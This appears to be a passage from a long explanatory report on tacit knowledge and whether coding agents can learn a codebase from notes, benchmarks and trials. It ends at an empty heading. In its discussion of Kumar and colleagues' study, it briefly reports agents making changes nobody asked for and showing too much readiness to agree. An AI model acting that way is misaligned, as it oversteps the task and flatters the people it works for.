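The test doesn't measure learning from one session to the next. Every game is new, and nothing the agent learns in one game has to help in another. An agent could score 99.9% even if it forgot each game as soon as it ended. It needs in-context learning over a long session, the same ability that lets an assistant follow a correction for the rest of a conversation.

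Learn2Play Bench comes closer to testing repeated sessions, but its highest agent scores didn't come from separate sessions either. In OpenCode, Claude Code and Codex, the earlier episodes of a trial stayed available in the same session, and the researchers switched off the notes that Claude Code normally keeps for later sessions. Five other methods start each episode with a fresh prompt and carry experience into it, which is closer to what happens when a user comes back another day. With Opus 5, the best of these had a learning gain of 12.3 points, compared with 27.1 in Claude Code.

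## Tacit knowledge and what written notes can carry

An agent that has worked out the king's taste in the poisoning game could pass it on in a one-sentence note. Much of what people learn at work is harder to pass on. An experienced buyer may sense during a phone call that a supplier will deliver late, yet be unable to explain how she knows. Tacit knowledge is knowledge gained by practice that its holders have not written down or cannot fully put into words. It matters for deployed models because their weights stay fixed, so nearly everything they keep between sessions is text.

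### More than people can tell

The term goes back to Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher. In his book *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), which Monoskop's *Michael Polanyi* summarises, he started from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples is cycling. Polanyi's *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966) contains the rule that keeps a bicycle upright. The rider has to steer into a curve on the side to which the bicycle is tilting, and the radius r of the curve depends on the speed v and the angle of imbalance α:

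r ∝ v² / α

To stay balanced at twice the speed, a cyclist tilted at the same angle must steer along a curve with four times the radius. Cyclists follow this rule without knowing it, and a beginner who memorizes it still can't keep her balance.

Polanyi (1962) argued in *Tacit Knowing* that people can teach each other such skills without being able to put them fully into words. Instructions work, he said, only if the pupil makes an intelligent effort to carry them out, and in doing so the pupil discovers something the teacher could not tell. Medical students can read the symptoms of a disease in a textbook, but they have to learn at the bedside to recognise them in a patient.

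Polanyi concluded that all written knowledge depends on a reader who understands and applies it tacitly. Even with the note "write dates day-first", the reader has to see without being told that the rule doesn't apply to a date quoted from an American contract.

Sometimes people find words for such knowledge later. In an experiment Polanyi describes, Lazarus and McCleary showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain syllables. The subjects soon expected a shock when they saw those syllables, but could not identify which ones triggered it. In related experiments, some subjects worked out the signal and then deliberately avoided the shocks.

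### Naur's argument about programs

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur made a similar claim about software in *Programming as Theory Building* (Naur, 1985). He argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding of how the program deals with a problem, and that the program text and documentation are secondary. He called this understanding a theory, in a sense he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. People have a theory of an activity if they can do it well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

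His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The world that a program serves keeps changing, so programmers will have to modify the program.
2. To modify it well, a programmer has to see how the new demand resembles something the program already does.
3. Nobody can reduce the recognition of such resemblances to rules, any more than the recognition of a face or a tune.
4. Documents can hold only what their writers are able to express.
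5. The documents therefore lack an essential part of what a programmer needs to modify the program well.

In Naur's view, a program "dies" when the team that has its theory breaks up, even if it still runs and produces useful results. New programmers can take over the theory only by working closely with people who have it, much as a student learns an instrument under a teacher. He considered it "strictly impossible" to rebuild a theory from documents alone, and thought a new team should instead discard the old program text and solve the problem afresh.

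His main evidence comes from a compiler, a program that translates other programs into instructions for a computer. Group A had written it, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger programming language on a different computer. Group B had the annotated program text, written design discussions and personal advice from group A. Even so, in several major cases it proposed awkward additions that ignored facilities the documentation discussed at length. Group A spotted these cases instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without group A's help. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but the additions had made it useless.

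The computer scientist Donald Knuth agreed that programming is theory building, but he thought good enough documentation could tell later programmers all they need to know to maintain and change a program. Miller's *Defending the Incommunicability of Programs* quotes him on this. Knuth's method, literate programming, combines code with an essay that explains it.

Miller defends Naur by pointing out that having a theory is an ability. Someone could know every true statement about juggling and still be unable to juggle, so no text can be the theory itself. This is a good argument, but it doesn't settle the dispute with Knuth, because people can still gain an ability from a text, as they do when they learn to make dishes from a cookery book. Naur needs the stronger claim that readers cannot rebuild the ability from the text, and only experience can show whether this is true.

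The compiler story is weak evidence for that stronger claim, because group B had the relevant information and overlooked it. Dominic Fox (codepoetics), in *Holding A Theory*, suspects that group B didn't know which parts of the material mattered for its task. He thinks code and documents can convey part of a theory, especially if their authors arrange them to guide a newcomer. Group A also gave its advice in words. Its members could apparently answer each question once somebody raised it, but they had not usefully answered it beforehand.

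### Three cases and a test

Polanyi used "tacit knowledge" to mean knowledge that is hard to put into words, but people who write about software also apply the term to reasons that nobody wrote down.

In the simplest case, someone could write the knowledge down but hasn't. A buyer knows that a supplier's warehouse takes no deliveries after noon on Fridays, and she plans around it without mentioning it.

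Knowledge can also be scattered so widely that no one can assemble it. Suppose a company sends one customer two invoices for every order. Part of the reason is in a contract, part in an old email to the accounts department, and part in the memory of a salesman who has moved to another office. People could write down the separate pieces, but nobody knows which pieces exist or that they belong together.

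A skill is hardest to capture in notes when its holder cannot put it into words, such as the buyer's ability to sense that a delivery will be late. She may say that the supplier "sounded evasive", but a colleague with only that description won't know what to listen for.

A handover can show which case applies. The expert writes out what she knows, a successor takes over with the notes, and someone checks whether performance recovers. A second successor without the notes provides the baseline, because a capable newcomer gets some things right anyway:

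recovery = (with notes − without notes) / (expert − without notes)

The following figures are invented, and each score is the share of cases handled correctly.

| Knowledge | Expert | Successor without notes | Successor with notes | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse hours | 95% | 55% | 93% | 95% |
| Reasons for the two invoices | 90% | 50% | 66% | 40% |
| Judging a supplier's phone call | 80% | 50% | 53% | 10% |

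The remaining mistakes help show whether a task depends on scattered knowledge or on skill. Each invoice mistake can be traced to a fact that somebody knew, and adding that fact to the notes improves the next attempt. Longer notes would do little for the phone calls, but a few months of listening in on the buyer's calls might help a lot.

High recovery shows that the notes were good enough for that reader. Low recovery doesn't rule out that other notes could work, because the notes may be badly written or the reader may lack the background to use them. Naur's compiler example has the same limitation, and it also had no comparison group working without the documentation.

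Open-source software offers a rough natural version of the test, since the code stays public when its main developers leave. According to *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (2019), only 41% of the projects studied fully recovered their maintenance after those developers left. This figure doesn't isolate the effect of missing knowledge, because some projects found no one with the time and skill to take over. The projects that recovered are evidence against a literal reading of "strictly impossible", unless their new developers had learned from the old ones.

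### Reasons that a commit leaves out

The first case is common in software. Programmers could write down the reasoning behind a change, but a commit usually contains only the changed lines and a short message about what changed. In *Lore*, Stetsenko (2026) calls the missing knowledge the Decision Shadow: the constraints behind the change, the alternatives the programmer rejected and the reasons for rejecting them.

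He proposes that coding agents put this information in the commit message, in fixed fields that a program can search. In his example, a program loses users' sessions during long operations because a login service returns inconsistent error codes when a login expires. The fix renews the login after any error from a broad class. The message lists two rejected alternatives. Logins that last 24 hours would violate the security policy, and renewing them on a timer would create a race condition, an error that depends on which of two processes finishes first. The message also includes a warning to later programmers not to narrow the error handling without checking how the login service behaves.

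Without this record, the broad error handling looks careless, and another agent might tidy it up and bring back the bug. Reading the code more closely wouldn't help, because the code doesn't show which alternatives were rejected. As Stetsenko points out, a longer context window can't recover information that nobody wrote down.

Git permanently stores each commit message with the change it describes. The reason given in the message can still become outdated, for example when someone repairs the login service, so Stetsenko includes a command that lists constraints that may be out of date. He concedes that separate documents are better for decisions that affect a whole system, and that his format makes a record easier to audit but doesn't make it trustworthy. An agent can record only the reasons it knows. If a manager ruled out the timer in a meeting and never explained why, the commit message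 won't contain the explanation.

Stetsenko has not tested the proposal. He suggests an experiment in which two teams work on the same project for six months, one with his format and one with conventional messages. Among other things, he would count how often agents propose an approach that someone has already rejected. With only one team on each side, a difference in the teams' skill could easily hide the effect.

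The simulated intern did far better on hard tasks when it had the researchers' hints, which is some evidence that models can use this kind of knowledge.

### How a senior engineer gathers context

Someone has to collect scattered knowledge. In *The gap between a Helpful Assistant and a Senior Engineer* (2026), the software engineer Edward Yang (ezyang) describes how an experienced engineer starts a large project at a new company. She reads code and documents, asks questions, watches colleagues handle incidents and does small starter tasks. An AI assistant in the same position would say it can help and start writing code.

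Yang illustrates the difference with a request for a simple calculator program. A user who wants it for herself would be baffled if the assistant also built an automated test suite, a crash reporter and a system for collecting usage data. But if she plans to release it to the public, leaving out the tests would be negligent. The right response depends on circumstances her request doesn't mention.

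He sees three ways to give a model this judgement. The user could write out the project's whole context, but she would have to do this again for every new project. She could instead give the model general, reusable instructions for finding the context on its own, though generic advice tends to be less useful. Finally, a model that learned continually could build up its understanding by working in the company as a developer does. This would take time even for a very fast model, because it would have to release a feature before it could learn from the release.

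These routes roughly match the three cases. Writing out the context suits knowledge that someone could write down, searching suits scattered knowledge, and learning on the job suits skill. A model can search a company's files much faster than a new employee, so its advantage may be greatest with scattered knowledge. But the agents that played poker with every earlier hand in their context hardly improved, so having all the evidence is not enough. Some scattered knowledge is also not written down anywhere, so the agent would have to ask people for it. Yang expects users to be surprised by a coding agent that asks about partner teams and the organisation's priorities, so an agent able to collect such knowledge might not get the chance.

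METR, a research organisation, measures how long a task AI systems can complete, and that length has grown steadily. Yang also predicts that this trend will break once tasks need more context than the software around the model can supply on the fly. He offers no data for this and doesn't say at what length the break should come.

### Whether notes can carry a skill

The third case is the disputed one. In *Programming (with AI agents) as theory building*, Goedecke argues that agents do build theories in Naur's sense. Their logs are full of guesses about how a system works, followed by checks and revised guesses, and he does not believe that anyone could debug a million lines of code without a theory. But the agent loses its theory when the session ends, so it starts each new session like a team that has inherited a program after all its programmers have left.

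Agents still make working changes, which is evidence against Naur's "strictly impossible", a claim Goedecke also considers overstated. But the changes may rely on similar programs in the training data. Goedecke finds that agents do well with common kinds of software and may struggle with unusual ones. He rejects about 80% of their output at first glance, usually because it doesn't fit his understanding of the system, and only about 10% ends up in his code. These are one programmer's estimates, but they suggest he knows a good deal about his systems that the agents have not picked up from the files.

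Others deny that a model can have a theory at all. A programmer writing as Dave takes this view in *Go read Peter Naur's "Programming as Theory Building" and then come back* (2025), and Miller thinks only a human can have one. Burke (2026), in *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents*, concludes that if Naur is right, the programmer has to carry the whole theory, because the model does not learn during a session. Burke himself leans toward Knuth, and he has built a system that keeps explanation, code and tests in one file so that an agent reads them together. He has not yet measured whether this helps.

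Part of this dispute is about what "theory" means, since a definition that requires a human mind rules out models in advance. The handover test avoids this problem. If an agent with good notes handles new demands on a program as well as the people who built it, the notes have carried the knowledge that mattered, whether or not that knowledge counts as a theory.

Notes can also contain examples. Polanyi observed that definitions ultimately rely on pointing at examples. A user who can't describe her company's tone can paste in twenty old letters, and the model may pick up the tone through in-context learning. But it has to do so again in every session, and the letters take up room in the context each time.

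Knowledge can also be written as a program. Monperrus (2026), in *Knowledge as Code*, gives the invented example of a radiotherapy machine whose strength drifts over time. A program measures the dose at a depth of 10 centimetres and stores the resulting number for later calculations. A test repeats the measurement and fails if the calculated dose is off by 2% or more. A written note with the same number would go out of date without anyone noticing.

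A program can even use written knowledge that is useless to a person. Polanyi's formula for balancing a bicycle doesn't help a cyclist, but a machine that measures speed and tilt could calculate the curve and steer accordingly. An agent could therefore use tools to perform some human skills, provided someone has found the rule behind them. Other skills, such as telling from a supplier's voice that a delivery will be late, have no known rule.

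## AI coding assistants in codebases they do not know

People who have worked on a program for years can change it quickly, partly because they already know things a newcomer has to find out. Suppose a company wants its invoicing program to print the customer's order number on every invoice. A developer with two years on the program knows which of its 3,000 files builds the invoice. She knows that one of the automatic tests sometimes fails for no reason, and that the colleague who reviews her changes rejects any that add an outside library. She also knows, though nobody has written it down, that the order number has to go at the end of the record because the accounting department's program reads the fields by position.

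A coding agent that starts with none of this knowledge can find the right file by searching. It can discover the unreliable test by running the tests several times, and it might infer the reviewer's preferences from old rejected changes if it has access to them. But nothing in the repository points to the accounting program. If the agent puts the order number first, every test passes and the accounts are wrong the next day. The agent has broken an unwritten contract, which is the programmers' term for what one part of a system relies on another part to do.

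### Developers who knew the code

In early 2025, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (*Sharp Tools*, 2025) watched 19 Microsoft employees use Cursor's agent, running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on open-source projects to which the employees had already contributed. In sessions of about an hour, the participants took on 33 open issues (bug reports and feature requests). They dropped four for outside reasons, such as doubts that the issue was valid, and were satisfied with the fix for 16 of the other 29 (55%).

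The researchers recorded when a developer told the agent something about the project that was not in the issue or the test output, for example, that the team doesn't usually set an upper limit on a version number. Developers solved 14 of the 22 issues in which they shared such knowledge, and 2 of the 7 in which they did not. If sharing it made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur by chance about 12% of the time, so the result is suggestive at best.

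Developers who knew a project better told the agent more. Those with over ten commits in the previous four months included such knowledge in 70% of their requests for code changes, compared with 48% for the others. Developers also included it more often when they asked the agent to revise its work (65%) than when they asked for something new (49%). The agent's mistakes seem to have reminded them what to tell it, much as a user may not think to mention a date format until she sees a wrong date.

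Kumar and colleagues give two examples of problems they attribute to missing tacit knowledge. In one, the agent started tests that ran for a long time. The developer knew from experience that this meant the tests were failing, but did not tell the agent and worked on the issue by hand until the agent discovered the failure. In the other, the developer distrusted the agent's explanation of the code because it seemed to contradict a project maintainer's comments on the issue.

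Neither example is very strong evidence. In the first, missing knowledge only delayed the agent, and in the second, the agent could have read the relevant comments because the maintainer had written them down. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) describes missing tacit knowledge as the main barrier in the study by Kumar and colleagues. Kumar and colleagues list it as one of seven problems, which they don't rank. The others include changes nobody asked for, long-winded explanations and too much readiness to agree.

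Developers who split an issue into steps solved 83% of their issues, while those who gave the agent the whole issue at once solved 38%. The first group also read the existing code themselves more often, so it is hard to tell whether the steps or the reading helped. Most participants had never used Cursor, and current models are much stronger than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Trials with experienced developers

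An agent that finds its way around a project quickly should help a newcomer more than a developer who already knows the project. If the agent takes five minutes to find the right file, it saves 35 minutes for a newcomer who would need 40, but wastes four minutes for a developer who would need one.

METR ran a randomized trial in early 2025 with developers who knew their codebases well. According to the abstract, quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 developers did 246 tasks in mature projects that they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools, which were mostly Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer with the tools, but the developers believed the tools had saved them about 20% of the time. The researchers named the developers' familiarity with their projects as a likely cause of the slowdown,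 along with unwritten context that the tools did not have.

This result is now mainly of historical interest because the tools have changed. METR (2026) reported on a second trial that began in August 2025, with 57 developers, more than 800 tasks and newer tools such as Claude Code and Codex. Ten of the developers had also been in the first trial.

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
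|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The second trial probably understates the benefit. Some developers declined to join because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants withheld some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR thinks AI probably speeds developers up more now than in early 2025, but calls its data only very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

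TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, re-analysed the data and estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% for tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

The estimated gain from AI tools was larger for the returning developers than for the new ones, some of whose projects were smaller and less mature. This is the opposite of what we would expect if familiarity with a project made the tools useless, though ten people are too few to be sure. Still, the slowdown of early 2025 does not seem to be a permanent effect of knowing one's project well.

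Both trials measure how a person and a tool perform together. The person can supply the order of the fields or the reviewer's preferences whenever the tool gets them wrong, so a speedup is not evidence that the tool has learned them.

### Contracts that the agent does not look for

An agent that works alone has nobody to tell it what it does not know about a codebase. In *PRAXIS*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on KoCo-Bench, a benchmark of programming tasks from 25 specialised software projects. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, solved 19.1% of the tasks with the model DeepSeek V3.2.

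The researchers then gave the agent all the existing code that the correct solution relied on, so it no longer had to search. Its success rate rose by about a fifth, but only to roughly 23%, so finding the right files was a small part of the problem. Next they had the agent explore the repository and summarise what it learned about that code. Adding these summaries raised the success rate by only a further 4.8% in relative terms, or about one percentage point.

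Even with this help, the agent's failed tasks included writing a function that sets up a document search engine. The engine converts each passage and question into a list of numbers, then looks for the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. The function ran without an error message but failed every test because it broke two unwritten contracts.

One contract covers how text is converted into numbers. Elsewhere in the project, the code that handles questions puts each question into a fixed template before converting it. Passages have to go into the same template, or their numbers will not match those of the questions. The agent converted the passages without the template, which makes the search results worse but causes no visible failure.

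The other contract requires the function to enter its language model in a shared register, where later stages of the program look up which model to use. The agent left this out, so the later stages would fall back on a default model and produce wrong results, again without an error.

Somebody could write down each contract in a sentence. Jiang and colleagues identify three properties that make such knowledge hard for an agent to get:

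- It is latent. Developers pick it up by working on the project, and reading the code rarely reveals it.
- It is dispersed. A contract can connect parts of a program that are far apart, as the template connects the handling of questions to the handling of passages.
- The agent does not recognise that it lacks the knowledge.

The last property is the most harmful because the usual remedies don't work against it. An agent can search a repository or a store of notes only if it has something to search for. This agent never looked for information about either contract, and its written reasoning contained no sign of doubt. A larger context window or a better search tool would not have given it a reason to look. New employees also don't know what to look for, but a colleague who reviews their first attempt can tell them that they forgot the register.

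### Practising on code that already works

PRAXIS, a system by Jiang and colleagues, gives the agent something like that review. It picks existing functions in the project, deletes their contents and has the agent rewrite them. It then runs the old and new versions on the same inputs and shows the agent every difference in the results. The agent gets up to three rounds to fix its version, and if it still fails, PRAXIS shows it the original.

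The agent writes notes from these differences. Each note contains a rule, when it applies, the evidence for it and a confidence between 0 and 1. PRAXIS attaches the note to the function it concerns, and to related functions if the rule matters there too. When the agent later opens one of these functions, the note appears with the code, so the agent doesn't have to know that it needs the note. None of the practice functions appear in the test.

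| Agent and model | Tasks solved without PRAXIS | Tasks solved with PRAXIS |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, GPT-5.5 | 16.0% | 42.8% |
| OpenHands, DeepSeek V3.2 | 19.1% | 32.1% |
| SWE-agent, DeepSeek V3.2 | 26.0% | 35.1% |
| OpenHands, Qwen3.6-Plus | 26.0% | 27.5% |

The percentages fit a set of 131 tasks, so GPT-5.5 went from 21 solved tasks to 56, while Qwen3.6-Plus went from 34 to 36. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the notes help most when a model is strong in general but learned little about the subject in training. With DeepSeek V3.2, PRAXIS solved 42 tasks and the best competing agent solved 36. The researchers report that PRAXIS's advantage over competing agents was statistically significant for the average share of tests passed, but not for the number of tasks solved.

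The notes seem to be good. Two engineers rated 75 of them for truthfulness, and the average was 4.28 out of 5. About a third were business rules specific to the project, and nearly a quarter described undocumented assumptions between parts of the program. The researchers read 50 logs and found that the agent used the notes in 41, and that the notes made a real contribution in 36 of those.

Practice may matter less than Jiang and colleagues claim. They also tested a version that skips the practice and extracts the notes directly from the source code. With these notes the agent solved 27.5% of the tasks, compared with 19.1% without any notes. That is almost two thirds of the improvement achieved with practice. Jiang and colleagues conclude that reading the code cannot recover tacit knowledge, but much of the benefit may come from showing the agent a note at the right moment.

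Even with PRAXIS, every combination failed more than half of the tasks. Jiang and colleagues call tacit knowledge the fundamental bottleneck in this kind of programming. The remaining failures could be due to knowledge the notes missed, or to tasks too hard for the models.

PRAXIS can go on learning during real tasks, where it has no original to compare with. It raises a note's confidence c after a task in which the note contributed to success, and lowers it after a failure:

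success: c → 1 − 0.8 × (1 − c)

failure: c → 0.8 × c

The agent sees only notes with a confidence of at least 0.7. A note at 0.8 rises to 0.84 after a success but falls to 0.64 after a failure, which hides it. The task may have failed for an unrelated reason, and since most tasks fail, the procedure could hide many true notes. Even so, in the researchers' test, learning during the tasks improved results in three of the four subject areas and left the fourth unchanged.

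### Nineteen bugs in two projects

The codebase task in Continual Learning Bench tests whether an agent gets to know a project simply by working on it. Asawa and colleagues took 19 real bugs from two Python libraries. The agent first fixes nine bugs in tablib, which handles tables, and then ten in tenacity, which repeats operations that have failed. It starts each bug with a fresh copy of the project as it was at the time, and may take up to 40 steps. If its fix passes the hidden tests, it earns

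reward = 1 − (steps − 1) / 40

and otherwise it gets zero. A fix in 13 steps scores 0.70 and a fix in 9 scores 0.80. An agent that remembers from earlier bugs that tablib's main logic is in a file called core.py, and which command runs the tests, can save those four steps.

The table gives the average reward per bug without history and the gain from having it, for eight of the twelve systems.

| System | Model | Without history | Gain |
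|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | +0.16 |
| Plain context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.37 | +0.14 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 0.53 | +0.08 |
| Plain context | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.47 | +0.08 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.31 | +0.04 |
| Plain context | GPT-5.4 | 0.50 | +0.04 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | −0.04 |
| Plain context | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.35 | −0.08 |

Four of the twelve systems did worse with their history than without it. The average gain over all twelve was 0.03 per bug, or 0.64 over the whole series, which is less than the score for fixing one more bug in nine steps.

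The largest gain, Mem0's 0.16, may also be overstated. GPT-5.4 without history scored between 0.43 and 0.53 depending on the harness, and Mem0's baseline was the lowest of these scores and came from a single run. Measured against the highest, the gain would be 0.06, but that comparison is probably too harsh because the harnesses differ in other ways.

Ten bugs may be too few for an agent to become familiar with a project. Kumar and colleagues counted developers as more familiar with a project once they had made ten commits in four months, a threshold an agent only just reaches by the end of its work on tenacity. The developers in METR's study had an average of five years' experience with their projects.

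Nine or ten bugs are enough to reveal some kinds of learning. After the first bug, an agent could already know where the main file is and which command runs the tests, which should save it steps from the second bug on. Most systems showed little of this learning, perhaps because agents can find such things again within a few steps. Models may also know both libraries from their training, which would help them just as much when they have no history of earlier bugs.

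An unwritten contract may come up only once in fifty changes, so the series is much too short to show whether an agent would learn it. The score also doesn't reflect what reviewers would reject, since it comes from running hidden tests on the fix and nobody comments on the code. A longer series on one project, with a reviewer's comments on each change, would test familiarity better but would be far more expensive.

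An older benchmark, SWE-Bench-CL (Joshi, Chowdhury and Uysal, 2025), also tests continual learning in coding agents. According to Asawa and colleagues, nobody has evaluated frontier systems on it because its measure, whether a fix works, is saturated and can't show further improvement. Counting steps avoids this problem, since an agent that always succeeds can still take fewer steps.

### Introducing a project in writing

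Developers can also try to pass on what they know about a codebase in an instruction file. This has become common. In October 2025, Robbes and colleagues found about 110,000 files named CLAUDE.md and 37,500 named AGENTS.md on GitHub.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested whether such files help agents fix bugs and add features. The 138 tasks came from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had written instruction files. Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, running four models between them, did each task three times: without a file, with the developers' file, and with a file generated by the agent's own software.

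The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, and the generated files lowered it by 2%. Neither change was statistically significant, but the difference between the two kinds of file was significant (p = 0.038). The generated files raised costs by 23%, and the developers' files raised them by up to 19%. Agents with a file ran more tests and read more of the repository, but their success rate was seldom higher.

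Eight of the 12 developers' files contained an overview of the codebase. Agents with a file did not reach the relevant code in noticeably fewer steps, which agrees with the small gains in the tablib and tenacity series. An agent can search a repository in seconds, so it gains little from an overview.

Instructions about tools had more effect. Agents used uv, a program that manages Python projects, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. Agents often break other kinds of rules even when those rules are in their context, but they followed these. An agent cannot guess which tools a team prefers. Gloaguen and colleagues therefore advise developers to write down only what an agent needs and can't already find in the repository, such as unusual conventions.

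The study could hardly have detected the value of unwritten contracts. Many of the original task descriptions were too vague to test, so the researchers had a model rewrite them using the finished solution. The new descriptions specify what the result should do. In the invoice example, such a description would say that the order number goes at the end of the record, so the agent would no longer need the developer's knowledge. The researchers then scored the results with automatic tests, so a change that a reviewer would have rejected for its style could still count as a success.

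However, *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) cites a study in which instruction files helped Codex agents work faster and process less text, though that study did not control for how the file reached the agent.

The instruction files helped agents less than the notes in PRAXIS did, perhaps because the notes were much more specific. An average instruction file had 641 words for a project with more than 3,000 files, so it had little room for rules about individual functions. PRAXIS has hundreds of places for such rules and shows each one only to agents that open the relevant code.

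### Half a million lines in eleven days

Familiarity with a codebase is valuable to people partly because they read slowly. An agent that can reread the relevant code for every task may not need to remember it. The port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, is evidence for this view. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, had agents translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust, and he described the project in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026).

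Bun's port to Rust covered 535,496 lines of Zig and took 11 days. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how four groups of 16 Claude agents wrote the Rust version in about two days, with two reviews checking every commit for faults. None of the code would compile into a working program yet, and the agents needed about another 12 hours to fix some 1,600 compiler errors.

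A person who reads 500 lines an hour would need about 27 working weeks to read the old Zig code once. At ten tokens per line, that code comes to more than five million tokens, over five times what fits into a context window of one million. Each of the 64 agents handled about 8,400 lines on average, and none of them could have known the whole program. They worked without the general familiarity with Bun that a person builds up by reading.

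The agents had several substitutes for it. One was the old program, which defines the right behaviour for any input, just as the original functions do in PRAXIS. Bun runs other people's JavaScript, so a test can give the same JavaScript to both versions and compare the results, whatever language Bun is written in. Another was the compiler, which showed the agents where each error was.

Translating code also preserves its unwritten contracts. If the old code puts every passage into a template, a faithful translation does the same, even if the translator doesn't know why. In the invoice example, agents could translate the whole program into another language without harming the accounts, because the fields would stay in the same order, but problems could arise when someone asks for a new field.

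Sumner supplied much of the rest. He wrote the first line of Bun's Zig code in April 2021, so he had known the program for about five years, as long as METR's developers had known their projects on average. He decided to port Bun because he was tired of worrying about crashes. He made trial runs, and when the agents got in each other's way or worked too slowly, he changed the procedure, for example by banning slow commands and giving each group of agents its own copy of the code. There was only one port, so nobody can say how the agents would have done under an engineer who didn't know Bun.

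According to Sumner, Claude Code has used the Rust version of Bun since a release on 17 June and starts 10% faster on Linux. He says hardly anyone noticed the change. Willison examined his own copy of Claude Code and found a version of Bun that the project had not yet released. Sumner discloses that he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and that he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, so his account comes from an employee of the company that sells the model.

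The port shows that agents can work without familiarity with a codebase when the task is to preserve what a program does and they can resolve any doubt by checking the old version. Most software work changes what a program does, so the old version can't show whether the new behavior is correct. A better test of whether fast reading can replace familiarity would be to have agents and an engineer new to Bun add a year's worth of features to the Rust version, then compare the results with those of Sumner's team.

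## The argument that models fall short of a new employee

Bun's agents could manage without knowing the program because they could check the old version whenever they were unsure what the new one should do. Most jobs have no such reference. A buyer who wonders whether a supplier will accept a late change of address has to know the supplier or ask a colleague who does. In a June 2025 essay, Dwarkesh Patel made a widely discussed argument that models can't build up such knowledge, and that this limits their value to a company.

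Patel (2025) reasons roughly as follows:

1. People are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements as they practise. Raw intelligence matters less.
2. A deployed model does not get better with use as a person does.
3. Notes and prompts do not supply what is missing.
4. So the model stays at the level it had out of the box, even on tasks where that level is above an average person's.

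His evidence comes from the more than one hundred hours he spent building small tools with language models for his podcast. The tools were meant to turn automatic transcripts into readable text, pick out clips to post and help him write essays. These are short tasks with text as input and output, so they should suit the models, but he rated the results five out of ten. He still pays a person to do the transcripts. He says his editors became very good by noticing small things and thinking about what the audience likes, without anyone designing a training exercise for each part of the job.

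He concludes from this that less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear if AI progress stopped. That conclusion does not follow from the four premises alone, because a model that never improves may still do a job well enough from the first day. Suppose a model's work is worth 70 points a month, while a new employee starts at 40 and improves by 10 points a month until she reaches 90.

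| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Employee | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Employee's running total minus the model's | −30 | −50 | −60 | −60 | −50 | −30 | −10 | +10 |

The employee does better work from the fifth month, but she doesn't make up for her slow start until the eighth. If people usually leave the job after half a year, the company gets more from the model. If the model started at 95, she would never catch up. So even if all four premises are true, whether the company should hire her depends on the model's starting level, its price and how much there is to learn.

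### How Patel's argument changed

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel pointed out that AI companies pay for simulated tasks in which models practise using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. He argued that this training would be pointless if models were about to learn on the job, because people don't have to rehearse every program they might ever use.

The inference is weak, because teaching a common skill once is more efficient than having every customer's copy learn it separately. Patel raises this objection himself and accepts it for tools such as browsers. But he thinks people underestimate how many job skills are specific to one company. He describes a dinner at which a biologist said her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification is a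 textbook problem and that one could easily train a model for it. Patel answers that it would not be worth building a training pipeline for how one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for its next small task.

In two essays from mid-2026, he concedes more but also demands more. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he grants that developers can prepare models for common office tasks in advance. Models need vastly more data than people to learn such tasks, but the developer can spread the cost over billions of sessions. He writes that how much white-collar work can't be prepared for in this way is more a question about jobs than about AI research.

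The other essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, is about the work that remains. Developers can train a model to code by having a thousand instances attempt the same task in identical copies of a repository, but nobody can rerun a court case or an election a thousand times. A model would have to learn such work from a few real attempts. Patel now sees sample efficiency, or how much a learner learns from each example, as the main obstacle.

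In 2025 he saw no obvious way to fit continuous learning into current models. A year later he listed several techniques, including on-policy self-distillation, which trains a model that can't see a session to make the same predictions as a copy that has the whole session in its context. This moves what the copy learned into the model's weights. He no longer treats the design of the models as the basic obstacle, but he is more convinced that lasting learning has to reach the weights.

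### How long newcomers take

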